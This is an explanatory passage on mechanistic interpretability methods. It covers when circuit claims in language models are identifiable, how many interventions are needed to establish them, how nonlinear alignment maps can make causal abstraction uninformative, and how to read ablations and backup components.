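Sometimes only one explanation fits the results. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the Mary and John task. A set qualified if swapping its activations between prompts made the model's answer follow the swap at least a fixed fraction of the time. The smallest set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. In each of those five models, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so you can't tell from accuracy which circuit a model has.

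They also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish such a claim with a limited risk of error:

expected number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the permitted probability of wrongly asserting the claim, and D* is the average information each intervention provides for distinguishing the real network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, at least 300 interventions are needed. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. This happens, for example, when someone who can observe only inputs and outputs tries to distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

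He, Wu and colleagues established 220 of 223 such claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The guarantee covers only the exact claim, for instance that two heads are enough under a particular swap and at a particular success rate, and not any explanation of what those heads compute.

Researchers have also proposed guarantees for circuit discovery. Replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this instability. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove properties of circuits over continuous ranges of inputs, so far in vision models. Proving that a circuit works on every input in a range does not rule out other circuits that also work.

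### Mappings that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Researchers look for that part with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to each variable, swap the values of those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back to activations and run the remaining layers. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search normally allows only maps that amount to rotations.

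In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test can become uninformative without a limit on the map's complexity. If a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some map aligns them perfectly under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer. A sufficiently complex map can then do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Like a lookup table, it recognises the input, calculates the algorithm's variable, and after a swap chooses activations that produce the required answer.

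The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. Their algorithm for the Mary and John task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the alignment was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, the alignment score followed the 410M model's performance more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

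The layer that seemed to contain a variable also depended on the kind of map used to find it. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the results of the comparisons were hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but nonlinear maps worked almost equally well in every layer.

### Ways to choose between explanations

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones removes the theorem's guarantee that everything will match. But the restriction is justified only if the network represents the variable linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to know. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear result in the 410M model but say they cannot formally justify this. A linear map can also mislead, as the dispute about subspace patching shows. Preferring the smallest circuit does not fully solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not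 single out one explanation.

New inputs test an explanation better if they differ from the training inputs in ways the explanation should cover. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new test sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not occurred in training. A map that captured a general variable for the order of the names should have worked with the new names too.

Researchers can also test competing explanations on an intervention that nobody used to construct them. Suppose that in one explanation of the three-unit network, A supplies 0.375 of the output at x = 1 and a separate source always supplies the other 1.125. In another, B takes over when A fails. Both explanations correctly predict an output of 1.125 without A and 1.5 without B. With both A and B removed, the first predicts 1.125 and the second predicts 0, which is the true value.

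The remaining option is to accept several explanations for different purposes. He, Achterberg and colleagues distinguish what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the parts that carry out the procedure. For example, a cash register adds, may do so digit by digit, and may use gears or silicon. All three descriptions can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic standard, which accepts any explanation that predicts or controls the behaviour well enough. This is reasonable when the explanations predict the same effect for the change someone wants to make. If one implies that deleting a head will remove a behaviour and another implies that a backup will preserve it, researchers would need to delete the head and check whether the behaviour remains.

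### Unused components and unneeded backups

If ablating a component has no effect, the component was not necessary for this output on these prompts with this replacement value. The network may still use it. Another component may have compensated for the loss or already been supplying the same signal, or the choice of replacement value, prompts or output measure may have hidden the effect. Ablating likely substitutes as well, or inserting the component's signal where it is normally absent, can reveal an influence that the single ablation missed.

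Conversely, finding a backup is not enough to show that the intact network relies on it. That requires evidence from the intact network, such as the backup contributing to the output before any damage. In the three-unit network, B has no role as long as A works. The eight backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, however, together already supported the right name while the Name Movers were working, so they have some role in ordinary use.
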